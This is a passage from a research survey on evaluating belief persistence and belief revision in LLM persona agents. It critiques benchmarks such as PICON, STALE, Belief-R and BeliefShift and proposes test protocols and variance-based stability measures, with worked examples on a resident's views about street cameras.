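A reworded question must keep its meaning. "Would cameras cut burglary?" and "Should the city install cameras?" are different questions, because a resident can consistently say yes to one and no to the other. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same. Researchers should therefore vary the answer format separately from the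 wording, or they won't know which one changed the answer. The paper also distinguishes the choice of wording from the choice of model. Researchers can average over wordings to reduce their influence, because the wordings are a sample from many possible ones, but they should report differences between models separately.

Testing beliefs in a new session needs particular care, because an agent can remember a statement without still believing it. *BeliefShift* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks for long-term memory test whether an agent can recall what a user once said, on the assumption that it stays true.

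### Surveys that don't predict conversations

Most of the evidence on whether beliefs persist comes from agents without belief modules. It shows how inconsistent those agents' beliefs are, and a module would have to reduce that inconsistency.

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, compared what agents said in a survey with what they did in a conversation. The researchers gave each agent a demographic background and sometimes an instruction to take a side. They then surveyed each agent alone, scoring its preference on one of nine topics from 1 to 5 and measuring its openness to persuasion with nine yes-or-no questions. Next, they paired the agents for a discussion, and a judge model scored how much each pair agreed by the end, from 1 to 5. They call an agent's combined survey scores its latent profile, and consider the agent coherent if this profile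 predicts its behaviour.

With Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell as expected, from 3.76 for pairs with the same preference to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale, but the details were wrong. Pairs who both liked something scored 4.8, while pairs who both disliked it scored only 2.6. Telling opposed agents to take a firm stance should have lowered their agreement, but it raised it by 0.20. Among opposed pairs, the least open agents agreed the most.

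| What the agents should do | Models that passed, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Agree less when their preferences differ more | 5 |
| Agree more when they are more open | 7 |
| Polarise when told to take a firm stance | 1 |
| Agree as much over a shared dislike as over a shared liking | 0 |
| Agree equally on mild and divisive topics when their preferences match | 0 |
| Agree least when they are opposed and closed-minded | 1 |

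The study had no human participants, so its expectations come from theories of attitudes and persuasion, and pairs of real people might fail some of these tests too. The result for shared dislikes could mean that the agents dropped their dislike once they started talking, or that the judge mistook criticism of the topic for disagreement between the speakers. Only the first would mean that the dislike didn't last. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

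### Eighty personas and 63 people under questioning

*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested 63 people as well as eight groups of ten personas. Its software questions each one the way an interrogator questions someone with a false identity. It asks ten questions about matters such as age, job and children, then 40 more that build on the earlier answers. It looks up checkable claims on the web, and at the end it repeats the first ten questions. The eight groups were a commercial service (Character.ai), two models with extra training for role-play, and five systems that rely on prompts or retrieval. Kim and colleagues don't describe any of them as having a belief module.

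The internal consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of turns without a self-contradiction and the share of questions that received a real answer, so it is low if either share is low.

| Group | Free of contradiction | Really answered | Internal consistency | Same answers in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | – |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
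| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that no group of agents matched people overall, which is true on this score. But five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did. People scored higher because they answered questions that the agents evaded. Evasion is a serious fault in a simulated survey respondent, but it isn't evidence that a belief has changed.

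The last column is closer to a test of persistence. Kim and colleagues cleared the conversation and asked the ten opening questions again, so an agent could no longer copy its earlier answers. DeepPersona gave matching answers 92% of the time and Consistent LLM 31%. They then shuffled the questions and removed the randomness from the model's word choice. Five groups became slightly more stable, while Consistent LLM fell to 15% and OpenCharacter to 40%. For those two, reordering the questions may be enough to change the age or family an agent reports. There is no human figure for the new session, but few people would give a different answer about how many children they have.

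PICON leaves out preferences, values and personality, because real people hold conflicting ones without contradicting themselves. It can therefore show that a resident still has two children, but not that the resident still opposes cameras.

### Drift during a conversation

An agent can keep reporting a trait after it stops showing that trait. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), and also ran them without a persona. None of the models had a belief module. In one experiment, each agent talked for 18 turns to a partner told to keep the conversation going without giving opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the agent filled in a questionnaire about itself, and three other models rated the conversation so far without seeing the persona. Both scores ran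 from 0 to 36.

Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports of agents with a high-ADHD persona rose by 0.20 points, while model raters' scores for them fell by 3.5. The scores fell by 5.5 for GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The raters agreed closely with five psychologists on a separate sample of 20 texts, so they were probably detecting something real. The study has no human comparison, and a person with ADHD might also seem calmer as a dull conversation went on. Still, a researcher who relied only on self-reports would have missed the decline. An agent whose belief module stores "opposes cameras, −0.6" could show the same pattern, reporting −0.6 whenever someone asks but sounding milder each time the subject comes up.

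*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) looked for personality drift in models, mostly without giving them a persona. The study had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, and measured their personalities with questionnaires. Larger models drifted more, and adding a persona to the two models that drifted most didn't reliably reduce the drift. All nine models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old. The themes come from an experiment that measured how such a conversation changes people, so some change would be expected in people too.

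The conversation partner can have a much larger effect. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between customer and seller agents, again without belief modules. In 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, an agent took on its partner's role, which they call echoing. In one case, a customer started proposing packages to the hotel, and the hotel accepted. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and models that reasoned before answering did it only slightly less often (32.8% against 37.7%). About 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only among these, so checking whether the deal went through would have missed every case they found.

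Stronger role descriptions in the opening prompt did little to help the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed its partner in 64% to 73% of conversations. Requiring agents to state their role in every reply lowered the rate to 9%, though that test left out the Gemini models. These results concern roles rather than beliefs, but an agent playing a resident will express a camera salesman's beliefs if it starts talking like one. This suggests that a module should supply the belief at every turn, not only at the start.

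### Beliefs that change as text accumulates

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied models with no persona or belief module. Each model answered a question, did a task that filled its context, and answered the same question again. In some tasks, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, or researched them on the web, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

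GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after a debate, and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. After reading, models changed between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of their stated beliefs, and after web research they changed between 1.7% and 10.8%. Actions and stated beliefs didn't always change at the same rate. After web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated beliefs but 9.9% of its actions in tasks that implied a political position.

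Only part of this change can be drift, because debates and political books contain arguments that may give a model good reason to answer differently afterwards. Geng and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by hiding the sentences most similar to the survey question. On a small set of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after they hid 200 sentences. They conclude that the text's overall framing causes the change, not specific information about the topic.

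That conclusion goes beyond what the test shows. Removing two hundred sentences, perhaps 5,000 words, would leave most of a long book in place, and a chapter on liberty can bear on gun control without mentioning guns. A cleaner test would use an equally long text on an unrelated subject, and another would ask the question twice with nothing in between. The main results include neither test, so they don't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

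Strong models keep some beliefs steady without any help. Smolin and Wilder's method represents a model's belief about each case as one number. They fitted it to two ways of presenting a decision, such as a stated probability threshold and a bet, and used it to predict answers to a third. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers almost perfectly, even when the subject was also new. However, these were the models' own beliefs and the prompts were short, so an opinion that a designer assigns could be much less stable.

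### A protocol for a belief module

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, describes generalizability theory, which also suits this problem. The method divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources to show how far a score from one set of conditions would hold under other, equally acceptable conditions. Here, the scores are the agents' expressed stances, and the researcher wants to detect differences between agents.

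A test of a module could run as follows.

1. Create 30 agents with ten beliefs each, choosing stances that cover the whole range from −1 to +1. Some should go against the generator's default view.
2. Build three versions of each agent. One has only a persona, one has the full history of interviews and events in its prompt, and one has the module. Each version should draw on the same information about the resident. The control from the previous tests, which restates the belief in a sentence, is a useful fourth.
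3. Write four wordings of each question and four scenarios, and run every combination three times. That makes 14,400 readouts for each version.
4. Measure both words and choices, as in the editing and swapping tests.
5. Log the stored beliefs throughout. No relevant evidence arrives, so any change in the store is itself a failure.

Each repeat of a test should start in a new session and include fresh reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Sampling many answers from one piece of reasoning would therefore make the agent look steadier than it is.

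Some of the runs should also place the question after 20 or more turns of unrelated conversation, because echoing typically began after several turns. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' beliefs in games lost coherence over long interactions, and they warn that short tests can miss late failures.

### A worked example

Suppose the test produces these invented variances for stances on street cameras:

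| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between agents | 0.30 |
| Wording | 0.05 |
| Scenario | 0.10 |
| Repetition | 0.05 |

The stable share is the part of the total that comes from lasting differences between agents:

$$\frac{V_{\text{agent}}}{V_{\text{agent}}+V_{\text{wording}}+V_{\text{scenario}}+V_{\text{repeat}}}=\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.05+0.10+0.05}=0.60.$$

The tutorial calls this a dependability coefficient for a single readout. The scenario matters more than anything except the agent, so the designer should start with the scenario.

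The stable share must refer to a single readout, because averaging hides instability without making the agents any steadier. Averaging over all four wordings, four scenarios and three repeats raises the share from 0.60 to 0.89, because it divides the variance from wording and from scenario by 4 and the variance from repetition by 48. In a simulation where each agent votes once, the relevant share is still 0.60.

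The wording and scenario terms also have to include effects that differ from agent to agent. In *Stable Personas*, agents with the moderate persona scored 15.1 on average when the prompt described them with numerical ratings and 21.1 when it used ordinary text. Agents with the high persona moved slightly the other way, from 30.1 to 28.2. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave each wording one average effect for all personas, so most of this difference ended up in the unexplained variance. Their estimate that wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in self-reports therefore understates how much it mattered.

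### Agents who think alike

The stable share can be low even when each agent's answers barely vary, because it compares that variation with the differences between agents. Suppose the agents in another simulated town all oppose cameras about equally. The variance between agents is 0.005, and wording, scenario and repetition together add 0.015, so the stable share is 0.25, compared with 0.60 in the first town. But a typical answer in the second town is only about 0.12 away from that agent's average, compared with 0.45 in the first. If all the agents held exactly the same view, even slight variation in each agent's answers would reduce the share to zero.

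The share of variance explained by persona can overstate how stable agents are. In *Stable Personas*, persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, partly because the personas were so far apart. The low persona averaged 1.2 and the high persona 29.0 on a scale of 36. Agents with more ordinary differences could waver by the same number of points, and persona would explain a much smaller share of the variance.

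Researchers should therefore report the typical deviation (here 0.12 and 0.45) along with the share, and compare each agent's average readout with its stored stance. If the generator makes every agent sound 0.3 more favourable to cameras than its stored stance, the readouts will be perfectly persistent but won't match the stored beliefs. The tutorial gives a similar warning about ratings. If the judge rewards an irrelevant feature such as length, and some agents always write more, their higher ratings will look like a stable difference in belief.

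A perfect score shouldn't be the goal for a simulated person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analysed repeated survey answers from people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset. Of the variance in how far each answer differed from the question's average, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise.

That is close to the 0.60 in the first town, but the people saw the same questions both times, so a fair comparison would also give the agents one wording in one scenario. Their stable share would be between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on how much of the effect of wording and scenario all agents share. These invented agents would be too steady when someone repeats a question. They might also be too sensitive to its phrasing, but only a human study that varied the phrasing could show that.

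An agent can also hold persistent beliefs without resembling the person it represents. In the same analysis, people's earlier answers recovered 58% of the stable differences in how particular people answer particular questions, while predictions from a language model with a detailed persona recovered about 10%.

### When a new scenario is a reason to answer differently

A resident who opposes cameras on a quiet street may accept one outside a jeweller's shop that burglars have robbed three times. An agent that gave the same answer in both places would misrepresent this conditional view. The resident's estimate of whether cameras generally deter burglars shouldn't depend on whether a neighbour or a councillor is asking, but what the resident says about cameras might, since people can be more guarded in public. Asking the resident privately after the meeting would help to distinguish a change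 of belief from tact.

Scenarios also change people's choices in ways that no stated condition explains. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 tests from studies of how people handle privacy. In one study, people given either an anonymous $10 gift card or a trackable $12 one tended to keep the card they had when offered the other. In another, people revealed more about themselves on a casual-looking website than on a professional one. An agent whose choices stayed the same across these settings would be more consistent than a person.

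The twelve models in this benchmark averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. None had a belief module, and the scores are for whole populations of agents, so they don't show whether any one agent was consistent. The scale is also misleading for the tests of behaviour, because the printed formula uses the ratio between how common the behaviour is in the two settings. Agents who behave identically in both score 50, and a score of 95 requires the behaviour to be about 63 times as common in one setting as in the other, even if the effect in people was modest. A high score therefore shows that the agents reacted strongly in the right direction, but it doesn't show that the effect was the same size as in people.

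Before running a persistence test, researchers should write down which beliefs each scenario bears on and how far the answer should move, because almost any reversal looks reasonable in hindsight. A module with a causal belief graph can make these predictions. If it predicts that the resident's answer will move from −0.6 on the quiet street to +0.2 outside the jeweller's, a readout there of +0.2 counts as perfectly persistent and one of −0.6 counts as an error of 0.8. An agent could also do well on such a test by ignoring everything it hears, so researchers need a separate test of justified change.

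### How far published modules have been put to the test

No published belief module appears to have passed a test like this one. The closest attempt is *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026), which stores each agent's opinion as a probability. When an agent speaks, the text generator receives that agent's belief as one of nine phrases, such as "genuinely torn and balanced". A language model then scores how strongly the comment supports one side, and a fixed rule moves each listener's opinion towards that score, with stubborn agents moving less.

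After every round, each agent rated its own stance from 0 to 100 in response to a separate prompt, and the rating had no effect on the stored belief. Across 18,000 ratings for each of four models, the correlation with the stored belief was 0.98 to 0.99. This held over 20 rounds of conversation, more than most studies attempt. But every rating came from the same prompt about the same question, whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. Akbar and colleagues invented the town so that the models would have no strong opinion about it. That also made the generator less likely to depart from the stored belief, so a real dispute about cameras would be a harder test.

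Their results also show that a store can drift even when its update rule works perfectly. In one experiment, easily persuaded agents started with an average belief of 0.50 and heard only one another's opinions. The average ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The drift came from small errors in writing and reading the comments. With Claude, for example, a belief of 0.35 reached the listeners as 0.24 on average, and each round pushed the group further in the same direction. More stubborn agents stayed close to the values predicted by theory, because the rule kept pulling them back to their initial opinions.

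Yang, Flechtner and colleagues checked the stances expressed by Belief Engine agents on ten propositions, changing the stored stance while keeping the situation the same. A test of persistence would instead keep the stored stance fixed and change the situation. This would take little extra work in either the Belief Engine or Akbar and colleagues' module. Setting the uptake to zero in the first, or the weight of new evidence to zero in the second, would hold an agent's stored belief almost or exactly fixed while researchers changed the situation.

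## Testing whether beliefs change when they should

Because an agent can pass a persistence test by never changing, a second set of tests has to give it good reasons to change its mind, mixed with events that only look like reasons. Each test has four possible outcomes:

| | The belief changes | The belief stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| It should change | Justified change | Failure to update |
| It should stay the same | Drift | Justified stability |

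Some tests in the bottom row should include a relevant event. For example, when the council retracts its burglary figures, the resident should stop believing that cameras cut burglary but keep believing that they save money, because the insurer's discount still supports that belief.

A belief should also change by the right amount. If the retraction should lower a probability from 0.33 to 0.2 and the agent lowers it to 0.05, 0.13 of the drop is justified and the remaining 0.15 is drift. Researchers should write down the expected value for each case in advance, as in the persistence protocol.

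They should also report the two rows separately. Here are invented results for three agents on 100 cases, in 80 of which the belief should stay the same:

| Agent | Right when the belief should stay | Right when it should change | Overall | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Usually follows the evidence | 62 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 78% | 79% |
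| Always changes | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 20% | 50% |

The stubborn agent has the best overall score, although it never updated a belief. Scoring cases where the belief should stay the same separately from cases where it should change, then averaging the two rates, removes this advantage. With only two possible answers, an agent that ignores the evidence and switches at random in a share $q$ of cases gets $1-q$ of the first kind right and $q$ of the second, so it averages 50% however often it switches.

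### Keeping a conclusion too long

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, a test that scores models this way. It uses the suppression task, which the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. A model first reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late.

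In Belief-R, the model then reads a third sentence. "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library" makes most people less sure that she will study late, because the library might close. Most people keep their conclusion if the third sentence instead says that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. The dataset has 1,074 questions where the conclusion should weaken and 670 where it should stand. Wilie and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five annotators agreed.

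The tests covered about 30 models, all now old, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the smaller open models almost never updated their conclusions. Larger models did better, but those that were good at updating were usually worse at keeping conclusions that should stand. The highest average of the two success rates, for updating and for keeping conclusions, was about 50%. A program that always repeated its first conclusion would get the same score. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

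Some of these failures may have come from models reading the question literally. It asked what "necessarily" followed, and in formal logic the first two sentences still guarantee that the student will study late, whatever the third one adds. The majority's answer is the better standard for an agent that simulates people, but Belief-R doesn't show that these models were unable to revise a belief.

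*DeltaLogic* (2026) made small edits to the premises of logic problems and found a wider range of mistakes in small models. Some models kept their old answers, some switched to uncertain answers, and others mostly revised correctly but occasionally reversed an answer that should have stayed the same.

### Dropping a conclusion too soon

Models can also make the opposite mistake. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* tested ten open-weight models by withdrawing a reason for an answer they had already given. In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. If candidate B has both priority and the highest score, B is still the right choice after the user withdraws B's priority. In the matching case, B has priority but another candidate has a higher score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

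The table shows average accuracy (%) on this task and three others, one about tracking events in a story and two about logical inference. The figures in brackets are for models that wrote a short explanation before answering again.

| Task | Before the retraction | After, when the answer should stay | After, when it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 (74.5) | 93.1 (91.8) |
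| Story events (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 (79.8) | 56.4 (80.1) |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 (53.5) | 81.3 (80.9) |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 (41.2) | 42.3 (58.4) |

The first row is the clearest evidence, because every model understood the task and the remaining evidence was easy to use. In some written explanations, the model seems to have dropped B and compared only the other two candidates. Doing so treats the loss of a reason for B as a reason against B, a mistake that AGM contraction avoids.

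The logic results are harder to interpret because the models often got the original question wrong. On FOLIO, when the retraction should have changed the answer, the models were right more often after it than before. They may have abandoned their conclusion whenever a retraction removed its support, which would often give the right answer in these cases even if they hadn't followed the logic.

Prompting did little to fix this. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on answers that should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate. Training on examples of a task helped much more on that task, but the improvement carried over only weakly to the other tasks.

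A belief module with truth maintenance should avoid the mistake in its stored beliefs, but researchers still have to test the readout. If the conversation in the generator's input includes the retraction, the agent may tell a neighbour that cameras don't save money, even though the module still contains the belief that they do.

### When nobody announces the change

In the retraction study, the user says exactly what to withdraw, but people usually mention an event and leave others to work out what it changes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios about the users of an AI assistant. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The assistant should stop recommending cycle routes, although nobody told it that the cycling had stopped.

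Half of the scenarios update the same fact indirectly, such as a user who lives in Seattle and later sets up utilities in Portland. The other half, like the broken leg, change one fact in a way that undermines another. Chao and colleagues hid the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three questions about each scenario:

- Does the user still cycle to work?
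- Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Can you suggest a commute for this week?

The first question tests whether the assistant notices the change, the second whether it rejects a false assumption, and the third whether it acts on the change. Each cell below gives two success rates (%), the first for new information about the same fact and the second for new information about a different fact.

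| System | Notices | Rejects the assumption | Acts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

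Gemini detected 92% of the simpler changes when asked directly, but accepted outdated assumptions in 70% of the questions that contained them. A test that uses only direct questions about an agent's beliefs would miss most of these failures.

When new evidence arrived, the memory system LightMem found the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update. The old and new facts then both stayed in memory, and the generator had to choose between them.

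Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to make that choice earlier. When new evidence arrives, CUPMem searches for memories that the evidence might affect, including those on related subjects. A language model then decides whether to keep each one, replace it, mark it as outdated, or mark the current fact as unknown. The generator answers from the memories that are still active. CUPMem greatly improved the first two kinds of answer but acted on the change less often than Gemini alone did. GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker model, which may explain why accurate records didn't lead to equally good recommendations.

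STALE has no cases in which the old belief should survive, so it measures failure to update but doesn't penalize an assistant that discards memories too readily. *TRACE* reuses 200 of STALE's harder scenarios and adds separate tests of whether agents keep old information that is still useful. These tests matter because correcting one memory can change another. In *StaleBench* (2026), a memory system called ERASE corrected an outdated entry but, when it ran on a smaller model, also altered a neighbouring fact.

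Some of the expected changes are also debatable. In one example, a user accustomed to life in Portland finds a desert scorpion in their boot during a dry heatwave. STALE counts the belief that the user lives in Portland as no longer valid, but the user could be on holiday. A module that stores probabilities might reasonably lower the probability of that belief without abandoning it, so a test with only right and wrong answers would be a poor way to evaluate such a module.

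### Separating evidence from pressure

*BeliefShift* includes both kinds of case. Its 2,400 histories each cover between 10 and 50 conversations with one user, on health, politics, personal values or products. Annotators scored the user's beliefs after every conversation on scales from −1 to +1. In some conversations the user receives new evidence. In others the user receives none, but the model has an opportunity to nudge them towards another view. The rest either leave the belief alone or have the user contradict an earlier statement.

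Seven models, all now old, estimated the user's beliefs after each conversation. The most useful measure compares how often the estimates changed with and without evidence:

$$\text{evidence sensitivity}=\frac{\text{changes with evidence}}{\text{conversations with evidence}}-\frac{\text{changes without evidence}}{\text{conversations without evidence}}.$$

An estimate counts as changed if it moves by more than 0.15. A model that always changes its estimate scores 0, as does one that never changes it. When the models could search earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42. However, the measure ignores direction, so a model that moved its estimate the wrong way in response to every piece of evidence could still get a perfect score.

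Another measure, revision accuracy, covers that gap by comparing the error in an estimate with the size of the real change. If the user moves from −0.6 to −0.2 and the model estimates −0.3, the score is $1-0.1/0.4$, or 0.75. GPT-4o scored 0.83 and Claude scored 0.74. The paper interprets such results as a trade-off between following real changes and resisting drift.

A faulty drift score weakens the evidence for that trade-off. The printed formula is 1 minus a measure of how closely the direction of the model's change matches that of the user's. If the user's belief hasn't changed, the match is zero and every model scores 1, however much its estimate drifted. The reported scores range from 0.57 to 0.81, so either the annotators recorded some change in the users' beliefs, or the calculation differed from the printed formula. If the users' beliefs did change, the formula penalises a model for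 correctly following them.

The paper also overstates its results in claiming they show models changing users' political views. The histories were already written, so the tested models could only misread what the users believed, not influence it.

The same schedule of conversations would also work for testing an agent's own beliefs. Researchers could put a simulated resident through the same mixture of evidence, pressure and small talk, then compare changes in its belief readout instead of its estimates of someone else's beliefs. The correct answers would be harder to reuse, because annotators can infer a user's belief from what the user says, but the right belief for the resident depends on the module's rule or on how the real person responded.

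Researchers would also have to identify what caused any drift. Suppose the model's default stance on cameras is +0.5. An agent that moves from −0.6 to −0.3 might be moving towards that default or just becoming more moderate. An agent that starts at +0.2 gives a clearer test, because moving towards the default would raise its score, while becoming more moderate would lower it.

### What RECAP proposes to measure

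All of these tests score answers. Li and colleagues proposed RECAP (Reconstructing Causal Paths) to test the reasoning behind the answers of agents such as those in GenMinds. Its three principles are that an agent should show the chain of beliefs that led to its view, represent different ways of reasoning across groups and contexts, and revise its beliefs consistently when a hypothetical change affects their causes.

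Each test item would need a question about a difficult moral or social issue, a real person's interview answers annotated with causal links, and a task. The task might be to reconstruct the person's graph, explain a stance, or answer a "what if" question. Li and colleagues name three measures but give no formulas for them.

The first, motif alignment, is the structural similarity between the person's graph and the agent's. One way to calculate it is to count shared links. If the person's graph has four links, the agent's has five, and three match, then

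$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2\times3}{4+5}=0.67.$$

Before counting matches, researchers have to decide whether the person's "privacy" is the same concept as the agent's "misuse of footage", and how much credit to give a link that connects the right concepts but has the wrong direction or sign. A score of 0.67 is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because different people's graphs may share many links. Researchers should also score each agent against a different person's graph, and interview some people twice to see how similar their own two graphs are.

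Belief coherence measures how consistent the agent's reasoning is. An agent that calculates its stance from an acyclic graph would score well almost automatically, while written reasoning would need a judge to score it. The measure conflicts with Li and colleagues' idea of grounded incoherence, since an accurate copy of a person with conflicting beliefs would score lower for reproducing them.

Counterfactual robustness requires "sensible" changes after an intervention, but the proposal doesn't specify who decides what is sensible. In the camera example, researchers could check the fall in opposition by asking the interviewee the same hypothetical question and comparing the answer with the agent's. They would also need to ask about changes that shouldn't matter to that person.

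None of the three measures covers the second principle, representing different ways of reasoning. They also don't cover the reuse of causal links across topics, although Li and colleagues say this is a core part of the evaluation.

RECAP is a format for evaluations, not a fixed dataset, and HugAgent is the closest thing to an implementation. In HugAgent's surveillance survey, for example, people rated their support for cameras again after imagining that the city kept footage for only 48 hours, or that a community board controlled the cameras. Those answers provide a human standard for judging counterfactual robustness. HugAgent's appendix also describes annotated graphs and ways of comparing them, but the published results score models on how well they predict people's ratings and whether people think a factor has a positive or negative effect. Li and colleagues chose these targets partly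 to avoid requiring an exact match with a person's reasoning. No results for RECAP's graph comparison appear to have been published.

### Different graphs, same answers

Scoring answers can't replace comparing graphs, because two people can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose resident A worries less about privacy when the council publishes its rules on footage, and opposes cameras less because of that reduced worry. A's probability of opposition is 0.8 with the worry and 0.2 without it. Resident B also worries less when the rules are public, but opposes cameras less because publishing the rules shows respect for residents, and the worry has no effect on B's opposition.

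| Question | Resident A | Resident B |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about privacy if the council publishes its rules | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Worry about privacy if it doesn't | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Opposition if the council publishes its rules | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Opposition if it doesn't | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Opposition if it doesn't, but blurring every face removes the worry | 0.20 | 0.62 |

A and B give identical answers to the first four questions. For example, A's opposition when the rules are public is $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38$. An agent with A's graph would therefore score perfectly at simulating B on those questions, but would then wrongly predict that blurring faces would persuade B.

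The last question distinguishes the two residents because it changes the middle of the proposed chain without changing its beginning. A test of a causal belief graph needs at least one such question for each chain. Even then, answers that match the graph's predictions only rule out graphs that predict different answers to the same questions. An agent could also give all five answers without using a graph, so researchers still have to edit a link and check whether the answers change.

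In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) gave models examples that fitted both a broad rule and a narrower rule with an exception. The models often applied the broad rule to the exception. When later examples corrected this, the models often changed their answers to other cases as well. A test of justified change should therefore include beliefs closely related to the one that ought to change.

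### A transfer test for causal links

If an agent stores causal links that it can reuse, a link learned on one topic should affect its answers on another. HugAgent's interviews on three topics provide some evidence of whether this happens. Given a person's interview on one topic, GPT-4o predicted their responses to hypothetical changes on that topic with 63.1% accuracy. Given their interview on a different topic, its accuracy was 44.6%, compared with 39.8% given only demographics. For Qwen2.5-32B, the corresponding figures were 59.0%, 33.1% and 32.1%. An interview on another topic therefore improved GPT-4o's predictions a little over demographics alone, and Qwen's hardly at all.

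Li and colleagues argue that better transfer should be possible, since people's values recur across topics. They describe a participant who opposed denser housing because it might bring crime and supported cameras because they prevent crime. They also report that GPT-4o was tested five times on each of four people, and always did best with an interview on the same topic, next best with one on a different topic, and worst with no interview. But repeated runs on the same person aren't independent, so this is evidence from four people out of 54.

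The participant's views on crime also aren't an example of a reused causal link, because the link from denser housing to crime is different from the link from cameras to crime. The two topics share only how much crime matters to this person. A test of reuse needs the same causal claim to be relevant to both topics.

Suppose a resident says in an interview about cameras that councils publish their records only when they have something to hide. When the council publishes its records, the resident's probability of trusting it falls from 0.3 to 0.1. On housing, the module stores only that the resident opposes a new block of flats with a probability of 0.4 if they trust the council and 0.8 if they don't. Researchers then ask how the resident would react if the council published its planning records. Combining the two links gives:

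$$\begin{aligned}
\text{before: }&0.3\times0.4+0.7\times0.8=0.68,\\
\text{after: }&0.1\times0.4+0.9\times0.8=0.76.
\end{aligned}$$

The agent should become more opposed to the flats. This unusual link makes a better test than a common one, because a language model without it would probably assume that openness increases trust and predict less opposition. The rise to 0.76 should disappear if researchers delete the link or replace it with an unrelated one of the same length. The resident's views on a question that doesn't involve trust in the council should stay the same in every version.

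Researchers also need the real person's answer about the planning records, and they must keep that answer out of the agent's module and prompt. The person might distrust the council's police committee but trust its planners, in which case the link shouldn't transfer. An agent that applied the link anyway would show that its links are reusable, but it would simulate that person less accurately.

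## Comparing belief change in agents and in people

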